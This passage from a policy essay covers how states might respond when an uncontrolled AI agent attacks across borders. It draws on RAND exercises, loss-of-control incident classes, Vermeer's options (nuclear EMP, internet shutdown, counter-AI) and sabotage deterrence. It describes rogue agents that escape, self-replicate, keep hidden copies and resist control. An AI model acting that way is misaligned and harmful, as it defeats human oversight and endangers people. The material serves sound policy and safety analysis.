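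Terranova, whose article concerns armed groups using AI weapons, recommends dropping the word "unable" when AI is involved. The countries least able to stop such attacks will mostly be poor, and Terranova fears that stronger states would keep violating their sovereignty over a weakness that poor countries cannot quickly fix. Dropping the word would protect a poor country that was trying to help, but it would also leave the victim with fewer options, however many people the agent was killing, and give an unwilling host another reason to claim that it was unable.

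Bombing a data centre would also destroy other customers' machines and might kill its staff. If the agent had already copied itself elsewhere, the victim could start a war without stopping the agent's attack.

### Why officials wanted to know who was responsible

Beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran four two-hour exercises to test how people with policy experience might respond to such an attack. The 50 participants, including 17 current or former US officials, played members of the president's National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

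Before that news arrived, the players could not agree on a response because the choice depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

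These were short exercises with American participants, and the scenario's designers chose the culprits. But attribution can be slow in real attacks too. Hugging Face waited days to learn whose agents had attacked it in July 2026. The wait could be much longer if a host government refused to let investigators examine servers in its country.

The players identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The victim in the example could take these steps at home without the host country's permission, but they would only limit the damage and would leave the agent running.

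### If the agent spreads while the host delays

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses from those in which they could not regain it at all. Response plans can help only with the first group. Within it, Gruetzemacher distinguishes a system that actively resists control from an accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Responders need to escalate deliberately against a system that resists, but for accidents they need automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices crash.

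| Severity | Response to a system that resists | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| Class 1: significant limits | Network shutdowns, cutting off compute, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing up national networks |
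| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The hospital attacker is still physically a Class 0 problem, because that class covers measures up to shutting down one facility. But the government that could easily take this step refuses to. Gruetzemacher mostly leaves international politics aside, but notes that stopping a system entrenched across borders would require either coordination between countries or violations of their sovereignty.

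The framework shows why a delay could be so harmful. A recently escaped system may go through a short period in which it is highly capable but still depends on machines that people can identify. If it spread during the host country's weeks of delay, a later decision to cooperate might come too late. Shutting down the known machines would also not remove hidden copies, which could start again once the authorities relaxed their restrictions.

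Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do on its own if a catastrophically dangerous system had spread around the world. One option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take:

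0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, the pulses might not destroy the computers. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and data centres may have similar shielding. The pulses would probably severely damage power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concluded that using them may not be viable.

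Shutting down the internet would also be very difficult. One method is to have the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This would be easier because nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would require disabling more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Targeting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key cables could disrupt most traffic but would not stop all of it. At best, any shutdown would contain the system, and people would then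 have to hunt it down without the internet.

The third option was to use specialised AI. One type would copy itself onto computers and use up the resources the rogue system needed. Another would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thought such tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative and people could lose control of them too. Tight restrictions might make them too weak to defeat the rogue system, although governments could give them far more computing power than it could steal. The tools would also have to enter computers in other countries, which raises the same legal questions as a remote shutdown.

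Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. None of them makes sense against a single known server, which the host country's police could disconnect.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a strong state sheltered an uncontrolled system, other powers might threaten its AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival powers already deter one another in roughly this way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a country would hold back from trying to dominate others through AI, or from risking loss of control of a very powerful system, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme,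 attack its data centres.

The argument plausibly assumes that rivals have reason to intervene, because a state that loses control of a powerful AI system endangers them as well as itself. Large training centres are also expensive and hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the threat more stable by agreeing on how each side would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

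Rivals might not detect a dangerous project in time, or might attack a harmless one by mistake. There is no agreement on how much progress would justify sabotage. The country under attack might retaliate with more than sabotage, and an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could be more dangerous than the project it was meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to set thresholds, signal intentions and watch rival projects.

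The threat is also poorly suited to most havens. A small country may have no major AI project to lose, and attacking its rented data centres would mostly harm foreign customers. Sabotage works best against large training projects, but an escaped model may need only one server. Threatening the host country might not deter the agent either. For terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips and protecting model weights instead.

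Sabotage might have more influence on a powerful state that had captured an uncontrolled model and wanted to develop it further. But such states are also the most able to retaliate.

### Uneven responses to Grok

Governments have recently had trouble coordinating even when they knew which company was responsible. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Just Security reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network where Grok runs. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and California sent a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents.

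xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal. Each government could therefore protect people from users within its borders, but a user elsewhere might still make images of them. Just Security considers this an easy case that governments failed, because sexual images of children are not protected speech anywhere.

The response was quicker than that verdict suggests, since major jurisdictions acted within days and the company did change its product. Governments also had less need to coordinate because each could demand a fix for its own country. But an escaped agent would have no company to block its attacks country by country, and the victim would need the host country to act for the benefit of people abroad.

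Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign agreements to notify one another of serious problems and respond as far as their laws allow. This would go further than the round-the-clock contacts in police cooperation treaties.

Such an agreement would be most useful against a host that delayed. A host that had promised to respond within two days could not easily claim that weeks of silence were a reasonable effort, and the victim would have a clearer legal basis for countermeasures. A government that intended to refuse would probably not sign.
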